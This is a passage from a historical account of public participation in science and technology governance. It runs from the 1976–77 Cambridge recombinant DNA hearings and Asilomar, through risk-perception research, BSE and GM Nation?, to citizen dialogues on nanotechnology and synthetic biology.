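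The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had quarrelled with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He called a hearing for 23 June, which happened to be the day the NIH issued its guidelines, and a second followed on 7 July. Both drew overflowing crowds, and residents outside carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". Vellucci warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. He also asked whether such work would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any town, a question Asilomar had not settled. Councillors asked whether the risk was zero, and the scientists could answer only in probabilities.

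The council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the halt covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. The council later extended it into February 1977 and asked for a review board to advise on what to do next.

### The Experimentation Review Board

The city manager, James Sullivan, explained in a letter how he had chosen the board's members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He approached residents from different parts of the city and walks of life. He had rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents because he expected them to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were already divided over the hazards, and few who understood the subject would come without a fixed view.

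An official chose the board's members rather than drawing them by lot. They included a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital and an infectious disease physician. Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, became chairman. Another member, Sheldon Krimsky, was an academic at Tufts University who, in Scheffler's account, sympathised with Science for the People, so at least one member had prior views. Dalton writes in *DNA, Eventually* that the board had eight members.

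Cambridge Day (2026) reports that members met twice a week for four months, more than 30 times in all. They ran the proceedings like a jury trial and heard scientists argue both sides. They could also hire consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for laboratory plans. According to Scheffler, the research had to be safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". No witness could have proved that about a new technique, and in practice the members accepted research under extra safeguards. Supporters of the research had the better data, but in Cambridge Day's account they also argued more smoothly, which can sway any lay panel.

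The board sent its unanimous conclusions to the health commissioner in December 1976, and the council received the report in January. Members wrote that weighing the risks and benefits should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". They also thought it had helped that none of them felt obliged to worry about universities losing grants or researchers. Vellucci wanted the halt extended by another 90 days, but it was extended by 30.

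On 7 February 1977 all nine councillors, including Vellucci, voted for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). Researchers had to follow the NIH guidelines and several local rules as well:

- P3 experiments had to use *E. coli* of at least grade EK2, an NIH rating for weakened strains.
- Institutions had to train all laboratory staff, try to detect whether the bacteria had survived in workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses.
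- Each institution's safety committee needed a member from the technical staff and one from the community.
- A new city committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

The city banned anything that the NIH considered more hazardous than P3 work with EK2 bacteria.

### Comparing the two routes

| Yardstick | Asilomar | Cambridge board |
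|---|---|---|
| Reach | 155 people, then press coverage | Eight members, plus crowded hearings |
| Representativeness | Low: mostly people in the field | Moderate: varied occupations, but few members and no lottery |
| Learning | High on containment, low on how bacteria survive outdoors | High for the members |
| Independence of the organiser | Weak: researchers chose the guests and drafted the conclusions | Stronger: the city chose the members and gained nothing from the research itself |
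| Influence on a decision | Very high: federal rules the next day | Very high: city law within two months |
| Trust afterwards | Disputed | Council split 5–4 on the halt, then voted 9–0 for the rules |

The Asilomar meeting and the Cambridge citizens' board had great influence because institutions with the authority to act were waiting for their results. The NIH already had a committee in place, and the Cambridge council could use its public health powers. The board also started from expert guidelines, and it would have struggled to write its own containment system in four months.

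The residents' additions mostly concerned enforcement and the people doing the work. In the spring of 1976, Science for the People's MIT chapter had surveyed 150 technicians, students and others, and drawn attention to poor training and the lack of any system for enforcing safety practices. The Asilomar organisers had also recommended training and health checks, but the city backed them with inspectors and fines. This gives some support to the argument that lay people supply knowledge or priorities that specialists lack. It is impossible to say whether the extra rules prevented an accident, since Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from this research anywhere, including places with looser rules.

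Cambridge's scientists had feared that local rules would drive research away. In 1981 the council voted 8–1 to extend the rules to private companies. Vellucci voted against because he thought the work did not belong in a city of 100,000 people. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict ordinance unexpectedly helped to anchor the industry, which Scheffler attributes to firms and investors preferring known rules to the risk of a sudden local revolt. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, so the ordinance may be only part of the reason for the industry's success there, but the case shows that strict local rules need not ruin an industry.

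### Self-restraint or a way to keep control

Berg and many other scientists came to regard Asilomar as an example of responsible self-restraint. Researchers with strong reasons to continue had stopped, admitted their ignorance and let reporters watch them argue. Berg and the others believed this openness had kept the public's trust.

The protests in Cambridge do not fit this account well. Robert Neer, who later chaired the city's biohazards committee, told Cambridge Day that residents took the scientists' willingness to stop as a sign of guilt. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, describes about five years of recriminations after the conference. Trust may have recovered later. Specialists at a 1977 meeting dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become a dangerous germ, the NIH relaxed its rules substantially from the end of 1978,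 and Congress never passed a law to control the research. But that outcome also suited the scientists, and it is weak evidence of what the public thought.

Critics including Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study how science and society shape each other, say that specialists narrowed a broad question to laboratory safety and so kept the decision for themselves. Botelho (2019) writes in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* that scholars in their field have long criticised Asilomar as insular self-regulation. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that the organisers looked for a "technical fix" and left out the purposes of the research and its possible abuse.

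The critics are right about who decided and what the agenda left out, but a broader agenda might not have worked in 1975. Participants barely agreed on containment in the time they had, and debating weapons and the alteration of human genes as well might have left them with no rules at all. The Cambridge board brought in lay people, but an official still chose its question. Sullivan had asked it only about public health, so it put the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its remit.

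### Back to Asilomar in 2025

Asilomar became a model for scientists in other fields, and AI researchers met there in 2017. For the fiftieth anniversary, the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy worked with the Science History Institute to organise "The Spirit of Asilomar", held from 23 to 26 February 2025. According to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, 300 people from six continents attended. They included researchers, policymakers, business people, artists and members of civil society groups.

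The 2025 agenda included much of what the 1975 organisers had left out. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists biological weapons, research on dangerous germs, AI, and the release of engineered organisms outside the laboratory. Participants also discussed cells built from scratch and mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules.

Despite the longer guest list, campaigners and academics disputed the democratic legitimacy of any policy proposals the meeting might produce. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, reported their open statement during the meeting in *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). The organisers did include at least one such critic, Naomi Kosmehl of the campaign group Save Our Seeds, who attended on a grant as one of 50 "Next Generation Leaders". An attendee writing for ISAAA AfriCenter,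 part of an organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology, noted that few Africans took part.

Participants produced separate statements, which they called entreaties, instead of a single text like the one from 1975. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* explains that an entreaty needed at least 30 named authors or endorsers to be published. Thirty people were only a tenth of those present, so minority views could appear in print, but an entreaty does not show what most participants believed. In one entreaty, *On Trust*, Kong (2025) described the gathering as a "collective bubble".

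No public body had committed to turning the appeals into rules, whereas the NIH had done so with the 1975 statement. The day after the meeting, the Hoover Institution and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, held a workshop on the same subjects for 50 scholars, officials and business leaders.

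## From explaining science to consulting citizens, 1985–2004

In 1976 the city councillors of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked scientists whether the risk from genetic engineering was zero. In 1985 a group at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, saw demands for absolute safety as a sign that the public did not understand science. It wanted scientists to explain themselves better. By 2003 the British government was sponsoring hundreds of meetings to ask people whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. Research on how people judge risk contributed to this change, but two official mistakes about the safety of meat probably contributed more.

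### The Bodmer report

The geneticist Walter Bodmer chaired the group that wrote the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science* in 1985. The group argued that every pupil should study science until 16, that scientists had a duty to talk to the public, and that hostility or indifference to science weakened British industry. Miller, Bauer and colleagues recall in *The Public Understanding of Science – a generation on* that British scientists felt under attack during the Thatcher government, especially those doing research with no immediate use.

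Although critics later treated the Bodmer report as the classic statement of the deficit model, it said that wider understanding would not automatically lead people to agree, and it accepted that society could reject a technique on moral grounds. It came closest to the deficit model when it discussed nuclear power and medicines. It said that people demanded absolute safety largely because they wrongly believed that science could deliver it and did not know how large other risks were. It quoted the epidemiologist Richard Peto's estimate that, of 1,000 young people who smoke regularly, six will die in traffic accidents and 250 will die early from smoking.

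The group had little evidence that knowledge changes attitudes and asked for research on the question. It did cite a 1982 American survey. Among the fifth of respondents who knew most about science and took most interest in it, 90 percent thought research had done more good than harm, compared with 66 percent of the least interested. Knowledge might have made people more favourable, or people who already liked science might have learned more about it.

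### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues in Oregon had already found a different explanation for public fear. In the late 1970s they asked several small groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while 15 professional risk assessors put it twentieth. But when asked to estimate deaths in an average year, the same lay groups gave nuclear power the lowest figure of all 30. They were worried about an unusually deadly year, so the deficit model could not explain their ranking as an overestimate of how many people nuclear power normally killed.

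Slovic's team then asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as whether exposure was voluntary, and looked for ratings that rose and fell together. Most fell into two clusters, which Slovic described in *Perception of Risk* (1987). One was dread, which was high for hazards people saw as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom they harmed. The other was unfamiliarity, which was high for hazards that were new, invisible and slow to show their effects. Lay people wanted tighter regulation of hazards that scored high on dread, whereas the experts' rankings mostly followed the expected number of deaths.

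These standards can conflict even when everybody knows the facts. Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 100,000. Expected deaths are 100 a year in both cases. Someone who understands this can still reasonably think the second technology is worse, because losing a whole city may do damage that 100 scattered deaths do not. Explaining the numbers again would not change that person's mind, although a smoker who is afraid of traffic might well think differently after seeing Peto's figures.

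Slovic's early samples were small and came mostly from one town. He worked largely with group averages, which hide differences between individuals. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later found that dread and unfamiliarity explained only about a fifth of the variation among individuals. The research therefore helps explain why a society fears nuclear power more than cars, but it is less useful for predicting who will object to a particular reactor.

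### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern Britain. Nisbet (2026) recounts in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that the government at first assured people there was no risk to health. On 20 June the agriculture ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks. It had found lambs with 1,500 becquerels of radiation per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000. A lamb loses half its caesium in about 12 days, so on clean grass these animals would have been under the limit in about a week.

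But the grass stayed contaminated, because the hills' acid, peaty soils left the caesium free for plants to absorb year after year. Government scientists had expected the soil to trap it, as lowland clay soils do. In a parliamentary answer on 3 July (Hansard, 1986), a minister was still waiting for samples to confirm "the expected fall in radiocaesium levels". Three weeks later the ban became indefinite. The restrictions affected about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep, and the last of them ended in June 2012.

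The sociologist Brian Wynne and his colleagues interviewed hill farmers in Cumbria in the late 1980s. The farmers were used to unpredictable weather and prices, and they distrusted officials who sounded certain and never admitted a mistake. Officials had also told them to keep their lambs on the farm longer, although the hills had too little grass to feed them and the spring lambs brought in the farmers' only large payment of the year. Many wondered whether the caesium had really come from the Sellafield nuclear site on the nearby coast, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. There were no earlier measurements from the hills to show them.

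Wynne argued in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) that whether people believe a scientific statement depends partly on their relationship with the institution making it. The farmers did come to trust scientists from a local research institute who lived in the area and were open about what they did not know. Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, in *The science of the lambs*, quote a farmers' union representative: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

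Better explanation could not have solved this problem, because the officials were explaining something false. The case is weaker evidence that lay people generally judge risks better than specialists. The farmers knew about sheep and pasture, but they needed instruments to measure the caesium in a lamb. Nisbet reports that they valued the measurements, helped the monitoring teams and discussed the results with them. Comparable knowledge is also hard to find for a technology that nobody has used yet.

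### Does knowledge bring support?

By the 2000s researchers had enough surveys to measure how closely knowledge and support are related. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. Respondents had answered true-or-false questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and given their opinions of science or of particular technologies. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and education.

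The paper found a correlation of 0.08 between knowledge of science and attitudes to it, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between textbook knowledge and attitudes to science in general was 0.14. At that level, someone who scores higher on the knowledge quiz than 84 percent of people will, on average, be more favourable to science than about 56 percent of people. Textbook knowledge had almost no correlation with attitudes to GM food and a slightly negative one with attitudes to environmental science. Knowledge of biology and genetics was a better predictor of support for GM food, with a correlation of about 0.07 based on adding up the paper's estimates.

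Allum and colleagues concluded that the saying "to know science is to love it" has "at least a grain of truth". In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) found the same positive link between knowledge and support across much more of the world, in all but one of 144 countries. But like the American survey of 1982, these studies cannot show whether knowledge causes support.

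Knowledge can also divide people. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 Americans to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. People who knew more science or were better with numbers were very slightly less worried, with correlations of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. If ignorance of science explained low concern, they should have been more worried.

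Values made a far larger difference. People who favoured social hierarchy and individual responsibility rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility rated it at 7.4. The gap was widest among the respondents with the most scientific and mathematical skill. More skill went with slightly more concern in the egalitarian group (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less in the hierarchical group (−0.12). The researchers found that the gap over nuclear power also widened with skill.

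Kahan and colleagues suggested that people use their skill to defend their own group's position. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can lose that person friends, so it makes sense to agree with the neighbours. The researchers offered this explanation provisionally and asked for experiments to test it. The correlations are very small, and the quiz covered electrons and antibiotics rather than the climate. The study therefore shows that general scientific skill does not bring people together on climate change, but leaves open whether learning about the climate has an effect.

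Later experiments suggest that relevant information does change opinion, usually slightly. McPhetres and colleagues (2019) taught students about the science of genetic modification over five weeks and found that they became more favourable to GM food. Većkalov and colleagues (2024) told people in 27 countries that almost all climate scientists agree humans are causing climate change. The message greatly improved people's estimates of how far scientists agree, but it only slightly raised their own belief in climate change and worry about it, and had no direct effect on their support for public action.

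The deficit model is right that accurate, relevant information from a source people trust can change some minds, but the evidence does not support its larger claim that ignorance is the main cause of opposition. Kahan thought more information could help with climate change, but he said in *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012) that people must be able to accept it without feeling that they are betraying their own group.

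### Mad cow disease and the call for dialogue

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. The government asked a group under the zoologist Richard Southwood whether the disease could harm people. In February 1989 the group judged the risk remote but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong about this. Ministers and officials often repeated the judgement without the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the cameras.

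On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told parliament that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, and that the most likely cause was BSE. Nisbet puts the eventual death toll at 178, and farmers lost more than four million cattle in the slaughter that followed. An official inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips concluded in October 2000 that the government had not lied. Officials believed the risk was remote, but they were so anxious to prevent panic that they concealed how uncertain this was, and the public felt betrayed.

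More public knowledge of biology would not have prevented any of this, since even specialists did not know whether BSE could infect people. An honest statement in 1990 would have said that the risk was probably small but that nobody could rule it out, and explained what the government was doing in the meantime. Beef sales might have fallen sooner, but ministers would not have had to reverse themselves in front of a public that had been eating beef on their advice. The British government lost credibility by being too confident that beef was safe, much as Carl Sagan did by being too confident that the Kuwaiti oil fires would cause a disaster.

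In February 2000 the House of Lords science and technology committee published *Science and Society*, an inquiry into the loss of confidence that followed BSE and the arrival of GM food. The committee wanted direct dialogue with the public to become a normal, rather than optional, part of making science policy. The Royal Society, revisiting the Bodmer report in 2026, calls the inquiry a pivotal moment and notes that the committee criticised the deficit model for treating the public as a passive audience.

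Trust in scientists depends partly on who employs them, so the phrase "loss of trust in science" was never quite accurate. In a 2025 survey that the Royal Society cites, 87 percent of people in Britain trusted scientists who worked for universities, and fewer trusted those who worked for industry or the government. The hill farmers drew a similar distinction in the 1980s. Dialogue with scientists may therefore do little for people whose main complaint is about a ministry.

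### How a Danish consensus conference worked

Denmark already had a well-tested method. Its parliament had created the Danish Board of Technology in the mid-1980s to assess new technologies and encourage public debate about them. In 1987 the board held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. It borrowed the name and some of the format from American medical conferences at which doctors agreed on treatments, but it gave the central role to lay people. The usual procedure had five steps:

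1. The board chose a subject that parliament was likely to deal with soon, and appointed a planning group with a range of views.
2. It recruited about 14 citizens, at first through newspaper advertisements and later by writing to people picked at random. It chose among those who replied so that the panel varied in age, sex, education, occupation and region.
3. The panel spent two weekends studying background papers. The members wrote the questions for the conference and helped to choose the experts who would answer them.
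4. At a public conference of three or four days, the experts spoke and the panel questioned them. The members then withdrew to write a report on which they could all agree, often working late into the night.
5. The panel read out its report. The experts could correct factual errors but could not change the conclusions, and the board sent the report to members of parliament.

Because citizens wrote the questions, they could ask whether a technology was needed as well as whether it was safe. At Asilomar, by contrast, the organisers had set the agenda before the participants arrived. But a panel of 14 is much too small to measure national opinion, and the pressure to agree can hide a minority view.

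After the 1987 conference, the Danish parliament excluded genetic engineering of animals from its first national biotechnology research programme, as the panel had wanted. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, it decided to allow the treatment only for dried spices. The panels may not have been solely responsible for these decisions. Denmark had passed one of the world's first laws on gene technology in 1986, so its politicians were already cautious before the panels reported.

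Parliament had set up the board, so members knew where the reports came from and often received them when they had a decision to make. This arrangement depended on political support. The government ended the board's public funding in 2011, and the board continued as an independent foundation.

Britain adopted the format in November 1994, but without its route to parliament. The Science Museum in London organised a national consensus conference on plant biotechnology, paid for by a public research council that funded research in the field. The 16 panel members gave the technology qualified support and asked for clear labelling of GM food. No minister or parliamentary committee had asked for their advice, and none had to reply to it. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, a course on public engagement, describes the missing link to policy as a weakness that the government repeated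 nine years later.

### GM Nation?

British shops sold a GM tomato paste in the mid-1990s without much controversy. Public concern grew later in the decade, when North American soya arrived with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not tell which they were buying. This concern helped bring about a long halt to commercial growing of GM crops. In 2001 a government advisory commission recommended a national debate before ministers decided whether to end the halt. In *The origins of the debate*, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues connect the government's interest in a debate with BSE and a wish to regain public trust.

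The government promised to take the public's views into account along with its experts' advice. Gaskell (2004), in *Science policy and society*, quotes the official aim of informing ministers about the "nature and spectrum" of public opinion, particularly at the grass roots. An independent steering board ran the debate, called GM Nation?, on a budget of £500,000, less than a penny per person in the country. Many people thought this was too little, but the government disagreed.

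Organisers first held workshops, mostly with people who were not involved in the controversy, to find out which questions mattered to them. Participants raised choice, uncertainty, trust and the need for information, and these subjects shaped the questions for the main debate, which ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. It began with six large regional meetings, and then councils, campaign groups and local societies held their own. Estimates of the total range from 400 to 700 meetings. The organisers supplied booklets and a video of farmers, scientists and consumers talking, but most meetings did not use the video because it was dull. Anyone could fill in a feedback form on paper or on the website, and about 37,000 people did.

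The government had ordered a scientific review and an economic study at the same time, but kept them separate from the public debate. The scientific review came out on 21 July, three days after the debate had closed. Participants therefore discussed the crops without its findings, even though they said they wanted facts that all sides accepted.

### Two groups, two sets of answers

The organisers knew that open meetings would attract people with strong opinions. So they recruited ten separate discussion groups, 77 people in all, and excluded anyone with much knowledge of GM crops or involvement in the issue. They called these groups "narrow but deep". Each group met twice, and its members had two weeks in between to look into the subject.

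In the open debate, just over half of those who returned forms did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. Most people in the narrow-but-deep groups started with no fixed position. They did not want early commercial growing either, but they preferred delay to a permanent ban and were more willing to see benefits, such as cheaper medicines. Two weeks of learning about the subject made them surer of their views but no more favourable overall. They became more convinced of the medical benefits and also more worried about the risks, particularly the unknown long-term effects on health.

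The steering board's final report, in September 2003, concluded that people were generally uneasy about GM, that few supported early commercial growing, and that many distrusted the government and multinational companies. The board used the narrow-but-deep groups as a check, and argued that the activists in the open meetings did not have completely different values from everyone else. The psychologists Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend challenged this comparison in a letter to *Nature*. The groups' 77 members were too few to settle the question, and after two weeks of study they were no longer typical of people who had never thought about GM crops.

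### Did it fail, or did it report accurately?

GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003) reproduces a press release in which the environmental group Friends of the Earth took the result as proof that the public did not want GM. Environmental groups had urged their supporters to attend meetings and return forms. The biotechnology industry's trade body answered that campaigners had dominated the meetings and that the result did not represent public opinion. Each side had an interest in its own conclusion. The campaigners had done nothing improper, since the organisers had invited everyone and companies were free to bring their own supporters.

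The most useful evidence comes from an independent team that observed the debate from behind the scenes. Its members included Nick Pidgeon and Gene Rowe; Rowe was one of the two researchers who had proposed the nine criteria for judging public participation. According to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), the team spent 12 months collecting data on almost every part of the process. It also commissioned a survey of about 1,400 people just after the debate, in which 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it, and 39 percent did neither.

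Self-selection could easily account for the difference between the survey and the forms. If 36 percent of the population are opponents, and each is twice as likely as anyone else to return a form, opponents will send in about 53 percent of the forms. This is only an illustration, because the two exercises asked different questions, but it shows why 37,000 forms from volunteers can be a worse guide to national opinion than 1,400 interviews. The evaluators concluded that outright opposition was probably lower than the debate had suggested.

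GM Nation? was right about the general unease, since opponents outnumbered supporters by almost three to one even in the survey, but it exaggerated how many people had made up their minds. This need not have been a serious fault in an exercise meant to show the range of opinion, but the final report also identified which opinions were common, and newspapers reported that part.

The evaluators, as quoted in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*, also found most of the debate's aims unclear or difficult to measure sensibly, and thought the steering board had written its report too quickly and with too little money. The debate failed to reach most people who were not already interested, and around seven in ten people in the team's survey had never heard of it. Horlick-Jones and colleagues nevertheless called it innovative, and in their later book they credited it with producing serious discussion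 of a complicated subject.

### What the government did with the answer

The government had promised to listen, but it never said what kind of result would change its decision. Many participants suspected that ministers had already made up their minds. The evaluators thought the government was partly to blame, because many of its actions and statements "had the potential to undermine the credibility of the debate process".

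In October 2003 scientists published the results of three years of trials on British farms. They had found fewer weeds and insects in fields of GM beet and oilseed rape than in conventional fields, because of the weedkillers farmers used with the crops, but more in fields of GM maize. In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, opposed growing the beet and the rape and approved the maize in principle, with conditions. She said she would judge each crop on the scientific evidence. Her decision matched the trial results for each crop, but it went against the wishes of the many people who had asked for no GM crops at all.

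Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers therefore grew no commercial GM crops, which was what most people in the open debate had wanted. Public hostility may have encouraged ministers to set strict conditions and given Bayer a reason not to fight them, but neither the government nor the company said so.

Many participants and observers thought the debate had come too late, when companies had already developed the crops and the two sides were entrenched. James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis of the think tank Demos argued for involving the public while research could still change direction, and officials were already worried that nanotechnology would become "the next GM". But according to the Open University, the magazine *Research Fortnight* complained in 2005 that supporters of engagement never said who would get the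 power it was supposed to take from scientists. GM Nation? had not given citizens power, because ministers kept the decision for themselves and never said what would change it.

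## Public dialogue before the products exist: nanotechnology, synthetic biology and climate engineering, 2004–2024

GM Nation? took place after companies had already developed the crops. Holding the discussion years earlier runs into a problem that David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and laws depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and doctors warned about lead poisoning within a couple of years, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.

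Collingridge's advice for dealing with this dilemma was to choose technologies that would be easy to change or abandon if they turned out badly. He did not expect better forecasting to solve it. Supporters of upstream engagement wanted public dialogue at the early stage. They hoped citizens would discuss what the research was for and who would gain from it, as well as whether it was safe.

British experience with GM crops gave them an argument for this wider agenda. For *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues interviewed people who had regulated the crops in the 1990s. The official committee could assess the risks of only one crop at a time. Its former chairman told them that a single insect-resistant crop might do little harm to birds, but that the effect would be enormous if every farmer grew such crops, and nobody had a way to add the effects together. Worries about corporate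 control of food were outside the committee's remit, so people who had them argued about safety instead.

### Nanotechnology as the test case

Nanotechnology means making and using materials between about 1 and 100 billionths of a metre across, a scale at which familiar substances can behave in new ways. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined that tiny self-copying machines might one day consume the living world. In 2002 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation that had fought GM crops, called for a moratorium on manufactured nanoparticles over a more immediate concern, their possible harm to health and the environment.

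In 2003, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their 2004 report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, treated Drexler's machines as distant speculation and focused on loose nanoparticles. It recommended a public debate before opinions hardened. The government agreed, and in August 2005 it published a programme of ten projects and activities, three of which it funded.

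It did not fund NanoJury UK, a citizens' jury that met in West Yorkshire in the summer of 2005. The organisers included both promoters and critics of the technology, among them a Cambridge University research centre and Greenpeace. Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday (2007) report in *Democratic technologies?* that the 16 jurors were recruited through letters to people on the electoral register and through local youth and community workers. The jurors first spent eight evenings on young people, exclusion and crime, a subject they chose themselves. They then spent ten evenings of two and a half hours on nanotechnology and questioned six witnesses.

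All 16 Yorkshire jurors agreed that public money should go to long-term problems such as health and the environment, and that the government should be more open about its spending. They also wanted manufacturers to label all manufactured nanoparticles and test them as if they were new substances. No public body had promised to act on their recommendations. European law later required labels for nanomaterials in cosmetics, but there is no sign that the jury influenced it.

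Gavelin and colleagues wrote their review for the Nanotechnology Engagement Group, which the charity Involve had set up in 2005 to gather lessons from six British projects. The projects differed greatly in whom they reached. Small Talk, a series of 20 events costing £49,900, drew more than 1,200 people, mostly to lectures and panel debates. Nanodialogues cost £210,000 and worked with much smaller groups, including 13 residents of east London who discussed using nanoparticles to clean up polluted land. One of them, Debbie Perry, recalls in Stilgoe's collection that the group rubbed on a face cream said to contain nanoparticles without asking whether it was safe.

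Most people at Small Talk came because they liked science, and some had bought tickets. They were more favourable to nanotechnology than participants in the two projects that paid people to attend and did not tell them the subject in advance. Self-selection was also a problem for GM Nation?, but at Small Talk the volunteers leaned towards the technology.

The review's main advice was that public bodies should send staff to the discussions and afterwards reply formally, within a reasonable time, saying what they would and would not adopt and why. Involve had an interest in promoting more dialogue, but its researchers acknowledged that connecting the projects to decisions had been difficult.

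### A dialogue with a decision attached

One public research funder in Britain, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), did make that connection in 2008. It was planning a call for proposals on nanotechnology in medicine and needed to narrow the subject. It consulted academics, doctors and drug companies, as funders usually do, and also held two workshops in each of four cities, with 22 members of the public in each city.

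The participants discussed six possible uses that the specialists had already chosen. They liked drugs that reach their target with fewer side effects, and they liked early diagnosis because it would let people change how they lived. They worried that a device that diagnoses a condition and releases the treatment by itself would take control away from the patient. The council's expert advisers then recommended a funding call covering the two uses that the participants had liked best.

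Of all the nanotechnology exercises, this one had the clearest influence on research policy. The account comes from the physicist Richard Jones, who advised the council and had encouraged it to hold the dialogue, so he is not a neutral witness. The advisers might also have chosen the same two subjects without the workshops. Participants could rank six uses of nanotechnology but had no say in choosing them, so their influence came fairly late in the decision.

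Jones, a scientist who later advised a funder, writes that he first encountered public engagement, as opposed to explaining science, at a citizens' jury on nanotechnology. The jury may therefore have had a delayed effect on policy through him.

### The Dutch and French debates

The Dutch government appointed an independent committee of nine to run a much larger dialogue, held nationally between 2009 and 2011. The government wanted to hear about ethical and social issues that existing institutions had missed. According to Krabbenborg's *A democratic inquiry launched and lost*, the committee received about 120 proposals and funded 35 projects, including television programmes, science cafés and discussions between people of different religions.

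The committee rejected an environmental group's idea of sending naked women wearing nanocosmetics to the parliament buildings. It wanted reasoned discussion that balanced benefits and risks. That requirement was defensible for a debate, but awkward for groups whose job is to object. Few campaign groups applied in the first round and none got money, though the committee later helped them write proposals it could accept.

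The ethical issues disappeared mainly because of the form that project leaders had to fill in every two months. It had three questions about management, three about audience size and press coverage, and one about findings. The committee wrote its final report from these answers. The report's main conclusions were that public knowledge had risen by 10 percent and that people saw both opportunities and risks. The government had decided beforehand to use only the committee's reports, so what people had said in the projects did not reach policy. Krabbenborg led one of the projects and had reason to be disappointed, but the form's design supports her account.

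In France, protesters prevented much of a national debate on nanotechnology. The national commission for public debate planned 17 public meetings between October 2009 and February 2010. A group from Grenoble called Pièces et Main d'Œuvre, which objected to the close ties between research, industry and politicians, refused to take part officially. It used banners, websites and rival meetings to argue that the state had already committed itself to nanotechnology and was only asking citizens to accept it. Protesters shouted down speakers in several cities, and the organisers cancelled some meetings and moved others behind closed doors or online.

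In 2013, France became the first country to require companies to declare the nanoparticles they produce or import. But parliament had written this requirement into a law in August 2009, before the debate opened, so it cannot have come from the debate. The debate's timing also gave the protesters' complaint some force, because public money was already going into large nanotechnology centres, including one in Grenoble. Still, people who came to ask questions or argue for strict controls lost their chance to speak, and the protesters had no better claim to represent them than the commission did.

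### The Synthetic Biology Dialogue

Synthetic biology applies engineering methods to living things to design biological parts and, eventually, whole organisms. In 2009 the EPSRC and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC) commissioned a public dialogue on it, and the results came out in June 2010. The organisers recruited 160 people in groups in London, Llandudno, Newcastle and Edinburgh. Each group met three times, with scientists and social scientists present. The organisers also interviewed 41 people from interested organisations.

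Participants were both excited and frightened by the subject. They supported progress in general, but they worried that the technology would widen the gap between rich and poor, and they thought artificial life was worth less than natural life. They were firm that scientists should not regulate themselves. Grant and Gardiner (2011), in *Synthetic biology dialogue follow up evaluation report*, report that participants had five questions for researchers: what the work was for, why the researchers wanted to do it, what they stood to gain, what other effects it would have, and how they could be sure they were right.

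Only the last two have much to do with risk. The others are about motives, which researchers rarely have to explain except to their funders.

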